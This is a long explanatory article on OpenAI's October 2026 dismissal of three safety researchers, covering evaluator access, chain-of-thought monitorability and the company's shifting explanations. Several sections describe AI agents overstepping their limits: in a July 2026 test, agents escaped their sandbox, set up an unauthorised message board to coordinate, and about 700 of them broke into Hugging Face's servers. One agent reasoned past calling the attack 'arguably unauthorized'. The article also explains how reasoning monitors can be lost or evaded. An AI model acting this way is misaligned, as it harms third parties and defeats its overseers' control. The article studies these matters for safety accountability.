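# The dispute over why OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang

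## The three researchers and the events before they were fired

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says they mishandled sensitive information and broke its policies. The three say they followed the working norms of the time. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they allege OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this. On 9 October it wrote of a "breach of trust" but, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted, gave no specifics. The company also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, but Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt'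 firing of safety team members*, could report nothing concrete about what anyone had done. Much of the public detail about each accusation therefore comes from the person accused.

### Careers and jobs

Korbak's job was to watch AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own by running programs and using tools, for misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what an AI's developers or users intended. His profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme, is titled *Tomek Korbak*. It lists a doctorate at the University of Sussex on reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers), a visiting research position at New York University, and work on honesty at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. He then moved to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023. Its mission, according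 to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

The three researchers' four-page letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says he also co-wrote OpenAI's safety strategy and worked on why the reasoning of its newest family of models, Astra, had become harder to monitor. In the summer of 2026 he also became the technical point of contact for METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a serious incident involving OpenAI's own agents.

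Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research in 2023. Apollo tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before release, according to *Marius Hobbhahn*, the Foresight Institute's profile of its chief executive. It is best known for studying scheming, in which a model pursues a goal covertly. According to the letter, Balesni was one of the first people to notice that models had begun to recognise when someone was testing them, which complicates testing. At OpenAI he worked on evaluations of misalignment, its causes, and ways of monitoring models' reasoning. He too took part in the investigation of the summer's incident.

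Wang was a program manager on the safety team. She first came to OpenAI in 2019 as a policy research intern, later led a team at the AI Security Institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025. By the letter's account, she co-led the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. The three also credit her with coining the term "pacing" for slowing AI development to match safety work. The petition Pacing the Frontier, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, took its name from the term. Forlini names only Korbak and Balesni as members of the incident investigation, so the three people fired had not all worked on it.

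The three had worked on a paper together before any of them joined OpenAI's current safety effort. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025, argued that AI companies had a rare chance to see what their models were doing, and could easily lose it. Korbak, then at the AI Security Institute, and Balesni, then at Apollo, were joint first authors. Wang, also at the Institute, was a co-author, along with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and METR, and several people from OpenAI, including Mark Chen, now its chief research officer.

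### Chain of thought and monitorability

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Monitorability is how well people can tell what a model is doing from evidence such as its chain of thought.

The working is useful because developers mostly reward a model's final result rather than its steps, so there is less pressure on the steps to look acceptable. A model that has found a way to cheat may give an answer that shows no sign of it, yet still write "Let's hack" in its working, a phrase Korbak and colleagues take from earlier experiments. A monitor, usually another AI system, can read the working and flag such passages, and the company can then block the action, substitute a safer one or have someone investigate. OpenAI judged in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions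 and outputs alone.

Another reason is that nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer, which can perform only so many steps in sequence before it must produce the next piece of text. To go further, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person does with long division. On a sufficiently hard task, some of the reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, and current models mostly write it in language people can follow. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, and a monitor that depends on this tendency gives a weaker guarantee because the tendency can change.

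Several ordinary engineering choices could destroy the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. If developers train a model more heavily on results alone, its reasoning may drift away from readable English. If they reward reasoning that looks short or inoffensive, the model may learn to produce presentable reasoning that no longer reflects how it reached its answer. Researchers have also experimented with designs in which the model reasons in internal numbers and never needs to put its steps into words. The 2025 paper recommended that companies measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding which models to train or release.

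"Chain of Thought Monitorability", the 2025 paper, describes monitoring as imperfect and warns that harmless-looking reasoning does not prove a model safe. It also allows that a company might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large gain in alignment. The letter of October 2026 is stricter. It says that as long as companies rely on monitoring for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability. The researchers and OpenAI seem to agree that monitorability is declining. The letter quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and another co-author of the 2025 paper, as calling it "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

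### What an outside evaluator needs to see

An outside evaluator is an organisation independent of an AI company that tests its models or checks its safety practices. The public version of a product is of limited use for this because its safeguards hide what the underlying model can do. To find out whether the safeguards work, an evaluator also has to see how the company built them. When the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's defences against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it non-public prototypes of those defences, model variants with certain guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance. OpenAI also let the institute read the chains of thought of the models it uses as safety monitors. Most of this would also be useful to a competitor or an attacker.

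Investigators also use chains of thought as evidence after something has gone wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. METR quoted more than 100 passages of that reasoning in its private report to OpenAI. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed thirty of them in the published version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest.

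Evaluators and companies manage this by agreeing on terms beforehand. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. It could describe the broad scope and terms of the work, and OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published text. METR also acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with the companies it examines, and that it was aware while drafting that it might discourage them from inviting anyone to examine them again.

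All this requires people inside the company to answer the evaluator's questions and fetch the data. They routinely work with outsiders on confidential material. Knowing that an employee shared something sensitive with an evaluator is therefore not enough to judge whether they did anything wrong. That depends on what they had permission to share and what the rules were at the time.

### The Hugging Face incident

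In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. Agents left the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for information that would help them pass the test. No one had told them to. METR estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board they had set up themselves, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the attack, it called it an unprecedented cyber incident. A month later, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it called it a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

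The incident bore directly on the three researchers' work. Investigators learned much about why the agents acted as they did from their chains of thought. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but reasoned its way to continuing anyway. OpenAI also disclosed that an internal team had seen warning signs in late May, but that their significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July. This is a strong example for anyone arguing that safety staff should be able to talk more freely, although it concerns communication inside the company, while the firings largely concern how staff handled information, including with people outside it.

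### The bodies the letter addresses

The researchers sent their letter to three oversight bodies and asked OpenAI to share it widely among staff. The best documented of these bodies is the Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, weeks after dismantling an earlier safety team, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, would lead it. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, later took over as its leader. In the autumn of 2025, regulators in California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new business structure (Fortune, 2025). These agreements give the committee a standing outside the company that an ordinary internal panel lacks.

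Christiano, who had a long record in alignment research, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) announced that he was also joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and he described the committee as overseeing risk management. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he wrote that outsiders should judge companies by behaviour they can verify. The letter reached the committee within weeks.

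The Safety Advisory Group has a role under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for identifying and preparing for severe risks from more capable models. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised to take its finished review to both this group and the committee. The researchers do not describe the Mission Advisory Council, except to write that all three bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

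An employee who thinks a dismissal is unfair would normally take it up with management or a lawyer. By writing to the safety bodies instead, the three researchers treated their dismissal as a safety matter, which OpenAI says it was not.

### Dates

OpenAI most likely fired the three researchers between Monday 28 September and Thursday 1 October, though neither side's public statement gives the day. The three wrote on Thursday 8 October that OpenAI had fired them "last week", and the company also wrote "last week" in a post the next morning, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had broken the story on 1 October, so the dismissals probably happened by then. It is unclear whether all three were fired on the same day.

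| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11–12 July | OpenAI's agents carry out the main attack on Hugging Face | METR |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | OpenAI |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring picks up unusual activity on its own systems | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to the Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | OpenAI |
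| 29 July | Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, begin the first of three visits to OpenAI | METR |
| 16 August | The last visit ends | METR |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish separate reports | OpenAI |
| 1 September | The Information, a technology news site, publishes an article on the Astra model and how far people can monitor it; the three deny leaking it | Forlini |
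| 9 September | Paul Christiano announces that he is joining the nonprofit board and the Safety and Security Committee | Christiano |
| 12 September | Altman publicly commits to ongoing, employee-like access for independent evaluators | Korbak and colleagues |
| 28 September – 1 October | Probable period in which OpenAI dismisses Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Korbak and colleagues; CBS News |
| 1 October | The Wall Street Journal reports the dismissals and OpenAI confirms them | Forlini |
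| 8 October | The three publish their letter, with a post from each | Forlini |
| 9 October | OpenAI replies publicly and defends the dismissals | CBS News |

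## OpenAI's explanations from 1 to 9 October 2026

OpenAI explained the dismissals in statements to news organisations on 1 October, and again in a post on X on 9 October, after the three had published their letter. Both times it accused them of mishandling sensitive information. It did not say what the information was or what any of them had done with it.

### The statements of 1 October

An OpenAI spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that "these individuals mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broke "the trust essential to our work", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct involving people with access to confidential material. It gave AFP the same statement but did not confirm the three names, according to AFP's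 report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The names came from the Wall Street Journal.

OpenAI gave the Journal slightly different wording. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes OpenAI as telling the paper that it had fired the three for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Handling information means doing something with it, such as copying it or sending it on, while accessing it can mean just looking at it. The addition of "accessing" matters because Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email. She made that public a week after OpenAI spoke to the Journal, so the company's wording gives some support to her account of what she was told, though it has no bearing on whether she did anything wrong.

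The phrase "established company procedures" also concerns a point the researchers dispute. Korbak and colleagues wrote that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. The two statements may not conflict, because OpenAI could have had an ordinary confidentiality rule in force all summer while its staff were still working out special rules for METR. Settling this would require knowing which procedure OpenAI means and when it took effect, but the company did not name one.

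It is less certain whether OpenAI itself said on 1 October that an outside evaluator was involved. An AFP report in The Straits Times said that, according to the company, the violations included work with an external organisation that evaluates AI models. But this was AFP's paraphrase, and the OpenAI statement it quoted does not mention an evaluator. AFP also drew on the Journal's story, which had reported something similar from its own sources, and may have attributed that reporting to OpenAI by mistake.

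### What unnamed sources told the press

Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* that the Journal's sources said the three had shared confidential information with a third-party AI safety organisation. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information under investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Nolan, who relayed both reports on 5 October, wrote that it was not yet known exactly what information the researchers had shared or with whom. OpenAI had not named the organisation.

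The weight these reports deserve depends on who their sources were. Someone who had read the investigation's findings would know far more than a colleague who had heard office talk. The three researchers say they did not tell the media about their own firings.

The Journal's version fits two of the three accounts the researchers later gave. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and Balesni said the company had dismissed him for talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). It does not fit Wang's account, in which she read something she should not have seen but sent nothing to anyone outside. The sources may have simplified a case that differed from person to person, OpenAI may have suspected Wang of something it did not tell her,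 or her public account may be incomplete.

Bloomberg's sources mentioned infrastructure, which usually means the computers, networks and software on which a company trains and runs its models. The three deny leaking material for The Information's article, which was about the architecture of the models themselves and whether a new design would make them harder to monitor. If Bloomberg's sources were right about infrastructure, they were not describing that leak.

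An investigation like METR's could plausibly involve information about infrastructure, because anyone trying to work out how the agents escaped would want to know how OpenAI had connected its systems. So even if Bloomberg's report is correct, it does not show whether a researcher broke a rule or answered a question that OpenAI had brought METR in to ask. Nolan's account of the report also does not name METR as the recipient.

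Based on these fragments, Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers and promised to send it a demand for transparency. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the research organisation LawAI, declined to take a firm view because he did not know what the employees had shared or with whom. Bullock's caution was the better response to what was public at the time. OpenAI did not respond when Nolan asked for comment.

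### The reply of 9 October

OpenAI answered the letter within hours. Its post now gave the three employees' first names and said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News reported. The post also defended the decisions and said farewell to the three. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also wrote that it had never fired any employee for raising concerns. That claim covers the company's whole history, so the earlier dismissals are relevant to it as well as these three.

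OpenAI said it was "deeply sad" about the outcome and praised the researchers' contributions and their willingness to challenge ideas. It agreed with them that keeping advanced models monitorable would take a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. The only new reason it gave for the dismissals was the alleged further breach. According to the Associated Press, whose report ABC News also carried, OpenAI added that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

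OpenAI also responded with an internal memo, according to Forlini, so its employees may have heard more than the public. In their letter, the researchers had complained about communications both inside and outside the company.

In its answer to Fortune, OpenAI repeated its allegation of a pattern of misconduct. Forlini noted that the company did not link the firings to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI did not tell her that METR had nothing to do with the firings, so her report does not contradict Korbak's account of what he heard in the room.

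### How the explanation changed

| OpenAI's statement | What it says the three violated | What else it says |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October, to CBS News | Policies and "established company procedures" for sensitive information | The investigation found a pattern of misconduct |
| 1 October, to the Wall Street Journal, quoted by Nolan | Policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information | |
| 9 October, post on X | "Clear policies" on handling sensitive information | There was a further breach of trust; safety concerns were not the reason |
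| 9 October, to Fortune, reported by Forlini | Policies for handling information | The pattern included a number of violations |

From 1 to 9 October, OpenAI consistently said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies, and it did not switch to criticising their work or their opinions. This consistency counts slightly in its favour, since an employer that is making up a reason may change its story when challenged. But an accusation this general is easy to maintain, because OpenAI could have learned much more about the case, or changed its mind about which conduct mattered most, without having to revise it.

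The researchers' letter said employees no longer knew what was allowed, and asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The next day OpenAI called its policies "clear", a change that looks like a response to the letter. It did not quote a policy or say when it had told staff about it, so the statement shows only that OpenAI and the researchers disagree.

It is harder to trace what OpenAI said about the outside evaluator. AFP's report of 1 October attributes the claim of a link with an evaluator to OpenAI, while Forlini found no link with METR in what the company told Fortune eight days later. OpenAI may have become more careful because critics were by then accusing it of punishing contact with outside safety groups while it was trying to sign contracts with some. Or AFP may have attributed the Journal's reporting to the company, in which case OpenAI did not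 drop the claim. Both reports could also be accurate, because AFP did not name the evaluator and Forlini was writing specifically about METR.

### The further breach

OpenAI made the new charge in one sentence of its 9 October post. According to The News International, it wrote that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", and that it stood by its decision. An employer could use "breach of trust" for anything from a careless disclosure to deliberate deception, and OpenAI did not indicate how serious this one was beyond calling it significant.

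OpenAI also did not say who had committed the breach. It wrote of a single breach, but the three had different jobs and each gives a different reason for being fired. OpenAI might mean something they did together, something one of them did, or several acts it described as one. It more clearly accused all three of violating its policies, because it wrote that "they" had done so. But its published statements do not justify attributing the further breach to any one of them.

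The original sentence most naturally means that OpenAI found conduct the letter leaves out, since "uncovered" suggests a discovery and "beyond" suggests something extra. But OpenAI may instead have taken a more serious view of events the letter does describe. For example, an employee might say they removed the sensitive parts of a document before sharing it, while the employer thinks the rest was still sensitive. The employer might well say that the breach went beyond the employee's account, although both are talking about the same document.

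OpenAI had also raised the issue of trust before the letter appeared. Its first statement used the word, and Korbak says the company's head of safety told him in the dismissal meeting that they no longer trusted him. OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct on 1 October, so it was already claiming more than a single lapse before the researchers went public. But the pattern might consist of one accusation against each of the three, and the letter discusses all of these accusations. On 9 October OpenAI went further and claimed that the letter's account was incomplete.

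Korbak and colleagues wrote that they wanted their letter to respond to versions of events that were circulating, and they did not set out to list OpenAI's charges against them. Some of what they deny may never have been an official accusation, and they may have left out things that OpenAI told them in private. They may therefore have known about the further breach even though the letter doesn't mention it. If OpenAI raised it before dismissing them, they published an incomplete account of the dispute. If not, the company fired them without letting them respond to the alleged breach, which it now calls significant.

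The letter gives one reason to take the second possibility seriously. The researchers wrote that rumours at OpenAI included allegations about "a shared board-level memo". They said nobody had ever raised this with them, and they believed it rested on a mistaken assumption. OpenAI does not mention such a memo in the statements quoted here, and there is no public basis for treating it as the further breach. It would also be a little odd to describe the rumour as beyond their letter, since the researchers brought it up there themselves. But if nobody had raised it with them, people inside the company were discussing at least one accusation that the researchers had had no chance to answer.

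OpenAI wrote that its investigation had uncovered the breach, but did not say whether this happened before or after the dismissals. The breach could have been one of the real reasons for the firings, perhaps the main one, only if investigators found it beforehand. If they found it afterwards, OpenAI might still think it proved the decision right, so "We stand by the decision" does not show which came first.

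The letter and the posts of 8 October came before OpenAI's charge of a further breach, so they were not replies to it. The researchers had already made a general denial, writing that they had followed the working norms of the time and did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. This would cover the further breach if it consisted of sharing information with an outside organisation, but the denial about outsiders would not apply to something that happened inside the company.

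### Why an employer might stay silent

Privacy is one ordinary reason for a company to say little about why it fired someone. OpenAI did not confirm the researchers' names on 1 October, and used them only after the three had spoken publicly. Their privacy was then a weaker reason for silence about their own conduct, but explaining what happened might also expose other people, such as the executive whose email Wang could open or whoever received a document.

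Legal risk may also explain why OpenAI said so little. If it made a specific accusation that was false, it might face a defamation claim, and anything it said could be used in a lawsuit over the dismissals. In the week of the firings, California's attorney general had issued an investigative subpoena to the company as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and AI risks, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Nolan reported. Neither inquiry is known to concern the three researchers, but the company's lawyers would still have reason to keep its public statements short while both were going on.

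OpenAI may also have stayed silent to protect the information itself. If a leaked document described how its systems fit together, confirming the contents could do further damage. But OpenAI could have said which policy the three broke, roughly when, or whether the recipient was an evaluator, a competitor or a journalist, without revealing anything technical. It could also have given the three the details privately in writing. Korbak says that in his case OpenAI gave its explanation only verbally.

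A company would have all these reasons for silence whether its case was strong or weak, so OpenAI's reticence is poor evidence either way.

OpenAI has given no date, document, recipient or rule for the further breach. That makes it very hard to test, because an outsider would not know which records to ask for. Wang's account of the email is easier to check. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident she told the executive within minutes. If that is true, there should be a request to IT and a message to the executive, with times on both, and someone with access to OpenAI's records could look for them.

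The researchers also cannot easily rebut the charge, because OpenAI described the breach only by saying that it is not in their letter. Evidence on the points they discussed there would not answer it. Even if they published a second letter denying everything else they could think of, OpenAI could still mean something they had missed. Meanwhile, anyone deciding whether to hire or work with them knows that their former employer has accused at least one of them of something significant.

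## Korbak and his communication with METR

### The dismissal meeting

Korbak says he was fired in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, who told him that the company no longer trusted him. In a post on X quoted by Forlini, he wrote that a security guard "took my badge and walked me out of the building". He says OpenAI gave "the way I communicated with METR" as the reason, and he responded publicly, "Talking to METR was my job." He says OpenAI told him the reason verbally and gave him nothing in writing, and the Associated Press reported that he received no further details.

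Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, which is different from objecting to any communication. His reply would fully answer the objection that he should never have spoken to METR. However, someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell it something he had no permission to share. But it is hard to blame him for replying in general terms, since he says OpenAI accused him in general terms.

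Without a written reason, the public has only Korbak's memory of what the head of safety said. He may have shortened what he heard, and "the way" could be his own phrase. OpenAI disputed the researchers' version of events as a whole, but in the reply reported by the Associated Press, it did not address what anyone said in that meeting. The guard and the badge are weak evidence of how seriously OpenAI took the matter, because many employers take the same steps at any dismissal.

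### METR's investigation

OpenAI had itself arranged for METR to talk to its staff about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it had worked with METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment of how the models behaved, and that this had informed its own analysis. It had also brought in the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike to help check key findings.

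The outside team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked under a contract with METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and began work in its offices that evening. The plan was for two days. Because METR had raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month, for a total of six days.

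The agreement limited METR to seven questions about which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they had worked together or hidden their actions. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July. It also asked for one of the questions, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. METR was not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes. It also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

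METR could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request data, so it depended on the company for almost everything it looked at. For the first two visits, it worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of an intrusion. Before the third, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board, which returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. From this larger set, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was the name of an agent, usually one that had been handing out work to hundreds of others. They had previously thought it meant a stage of some project.

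METR could check some of this itself. It picked 100 messages from the board at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. It had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted, though it saw no sign of redaction. It also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

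METR published its report on 26 August. It estimated that about 700 agents had joined the attack, replacing earlier accounts of one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

Nolan reported that OpenAI drew criticism at the time for giving METR too little time and access. METR's description of its methods partly supports this criticism. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that people took a while to notice. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it. METR still praised OpenAI's cooperation overall, thanking the company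 for sharing more data than it had at first and calling the exercise an "excellent precedent". METR acknowledged that it has an interest in staying on good terms with AI companies, so its praise is weaker evidence than its description of what it could and could not see.

### What a technical point of contact does

Korbak was a technical point of contact in the investigation. Someone in that role answers an outside investigator's questions about data and systems. The letter does not list Korbak's duties, but METR's report gives a good idea of the help METR needed from people at OpenAI.

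For example, METR could not know what the first 285 transcripts left out until someone explained how OpenAI had chosen them. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions so that METR could test its method of dating the rest. It raised the limit on how much text METR's AI agents could process from 40 million tokens (word fragments) a minute to 400 million, and it gave METR a version of the model without the cybersecurity filters that had hindered the analysis. One OpenAI researcher went through a further 18.8 million entries with METR to confirm that they were not messages between agents. METR also spoke with nine researchers in some depth. METR does not say which of these things Korbak did.

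METR's conversations with researchers went beyond the seven questions. Several researchers said the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, well before the period under investigation. OpenAI had already described such boards in a public talk. One researcher remarked that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took assignments from one another. METR published the remark and added that investigating it was out of scope.

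METR also learned something about how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. In the published report, that passage is replaced by a note that OpenAI removed it to protect its intellectual property. So METR knew things that OpenAI considered too sensitive to publish, and the two had agreed that OpenAI could redact them. But the right to redact covered only what METR published. OpenAI had to rely on an employee's judgement about what to tell METR in a conversation or a private message.

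The short visits would have made this harder. Investigators with two days on site and a great deal of data need quick, full answers, and a contact who clears each one with a manager or a lawyer uses up their time. A conscientious person might share too much under that pressure, but it also gives the company a reason to want a contact it can trust to judge what not to share.

### The rules during the investigation

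Korbak and colleagues wrote that the investigation "was without precedent" and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They said that Korbak "made every effort to act within OpenAI's policies as they then stood". They also wrote that close communication with METR was essential to building trust, and that he had done his best to handle that communication with care.

These sentences describe his intentions, and a person can make every effort to follow a rule and still break it. The letter also says that he upheld the norms that had governed OpenAI's work with outsiders "since its early days". Those norms may never have been written down. If OpenAI had recently tightened a written rule, an employee who kept following the old norms could break it without noticing.

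METR's account supports the claim that people were improvising, but only about METR's access to data. The investigation grew from two days to six, and the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300. OpenAI also fixed problems with filters and usage limits that came up along the way. None of this shows that the rules on what employees could tell METR were unsettled, which is what matters for Korbak.

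In November 2025, OpenAI published a post about its work with external testers, including the confidentiality and publication terms that applied to them. The company therefore had experience sharing confidential information with evaluators when METR arrived, even if it had never let one investigate an incident of this kind. Such terms bind the testers, but what an employee may tell them usually depends on the employment contract, internal policies and managers' instructions for the project. Neither side has published any of these for Korbak.

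The letter objects that "conduct that was considered normal last month" may now be grounds for dismissal. That describes Korbak's case only if someone with authority knew what he was doing and accepted it. The letter says that Balesni checked in with his managers and that Wang had permission for her access to an executive's email. It makes no similar claim for Korbak, except to note that OpenAI had given him the job. Messages in which a manager approved what he sent to METR may well exist, and they would help his case a good deal, but he has not publicly mentioned any.

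### The principles of 22 September

About a week before the dismissals, OpenAI published principles for outside safety assessments. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with external safety experts, wrote the document. The document lists four areas that OpenAI wants assessors to examine and seven principles for how the work should run.

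One of the areas is the safety case for a model, at every stage from training to release. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether OpenAI's teams kept to the conditions they had set, and whether the training rewards deception. Another area is the safeguards around a model, which assessors would test with "grey box access", meaning that they can see only part of how a system works. OpenAI also wants them to test how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. Its agents had got out of a sandbox in July.

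The principles provide for deep access and require enforceable confidentiality. Companies would get time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and could ask for redactions.

None of this can have been the rule that Korbak broke during the investigation, since METR's last visit had ended five weeks earlier. The principles might be relevant if he was still in touch with METR after 22 September, but neither side has dated the exchanges that OpenAI objected to. Even if he was, they would be an odd basis for dismissing someone, because they mainly concern how assessors and companies should deal with each other. A promise to give METR deep access would not entitle an individual employee to decide what that access included. METR's duty of confidentiality would limit the damage from sending it something it was not supposed to have, but would not make doing so acceptable.

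The principles are better evidence of what OpenAI wanted in late September. The company asked in them for outsiders who would "challenge our assumptions" and reach their own conclusions. This fits its later denial that it fired anyone for raising concerns, and makes it less likely that OpenAI regarded all contact with evaluators as disloyal. It is only modest evidence, because a company can easily announce openness, and can welcome contact it controls while punishing contact it doesn't. Nolan made a similar point when she wrote that OpenAI was drawing a line between "sanctioned and unsanctioned sharing" just as the industry was starting to let outside groups in.

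The principles may partly reflect how OpenAI already worked in the summer. Companies often write down what they already do, and the provision on redactions resembles the deal with METR, under which OpenAI could remove any non-public information. But it is just as possible that parts of the document were not yet in force in July, and that OpenAI wrote them because the METR investigation had shown that it needed clearer rules. That would help Korbak's case.

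OpenAI went further on 16 November, when it announced a new round of outside assessments in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols included a part on "Employee discussions and attestation", so by then the company evidently thought that conversations between staff and assessors needed their own provisions. This would be consistent with there having been no clear rule before, as the letter suggests, but also with OpenAI believing that employees had broken an older rule and wanting to leave no room for doubt.

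### The report about Signal

On 22 October, two weeks after the letter, the Wall Street Journal gave a more specific account of OpenAI's concerns, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It also reported that OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said its use was not the sole reason for the firings. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the researchers were suspected of leaking model designs to an outside expert and that they deny wrongdoing.

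Greenblatt had been part of METR's team, so Korbak could accurately describe a message to him about the Hugging Face incident in early August as communication with METR. To someone in OpenAI's security department, the same message might look like a private chat with the chief scientist of a different organisation. This could explain why Korbak refers to METR while the Journal referred to an outside safety researcher. But EconoTimes attributes the disappearing messages only to "some" of the researchers and does not say which, so Korbak may not have been one of them.

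Many people who care about security routinely set their messages to disappear so that a stolen phone reveals less. But once a message is gone, OpenAI cannot check what the employee sent and may suspect the worst, and the employee cannot use it to show that he sent nothing improper. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The arrest may help explain why the security staff wanted to see personal phones, but it is not evidence against the three.

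The letter mentions neither Signal nor any request to unlock a phone. If the Journal's report is right, the three knew more about what OpenAI was looking into than they said in their letter. Korbak's statement that OpenAI gave him no details could still be true, because investigators can ask for a phone without explaining why. The Signal chats could also be the further breach that OpenAI said went beyond what the letter outlines. EconoTimes does not make that connection, and it notes that OpenAI's public statement did not mention Signal.

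In a separate project with OpenAI, METR and Redwood tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. This project ran from 21 July to 11 August and overlapped with the first two visits of the Hugging Face investigation. "The way I communicated with METR" could refer to either project, but the Hugging Face investigation is more likely because it is the only one the letter mentions in connection with Korbak's role.

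METR and Redwood know what their own people received from Korbak, but neither the Associated Press report nor EconoTimes quotes them on the dismissals. In its August report, written before the dispute, METR thanked OpenAI's "many forthcoming and collaborative researchers" without singling anyone out. METR may not have known what each researcher had permission to tell it.

### Readings that fit both accounts

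| Point | Korbak's account | OpenAI's public statements |
|---|---|---|
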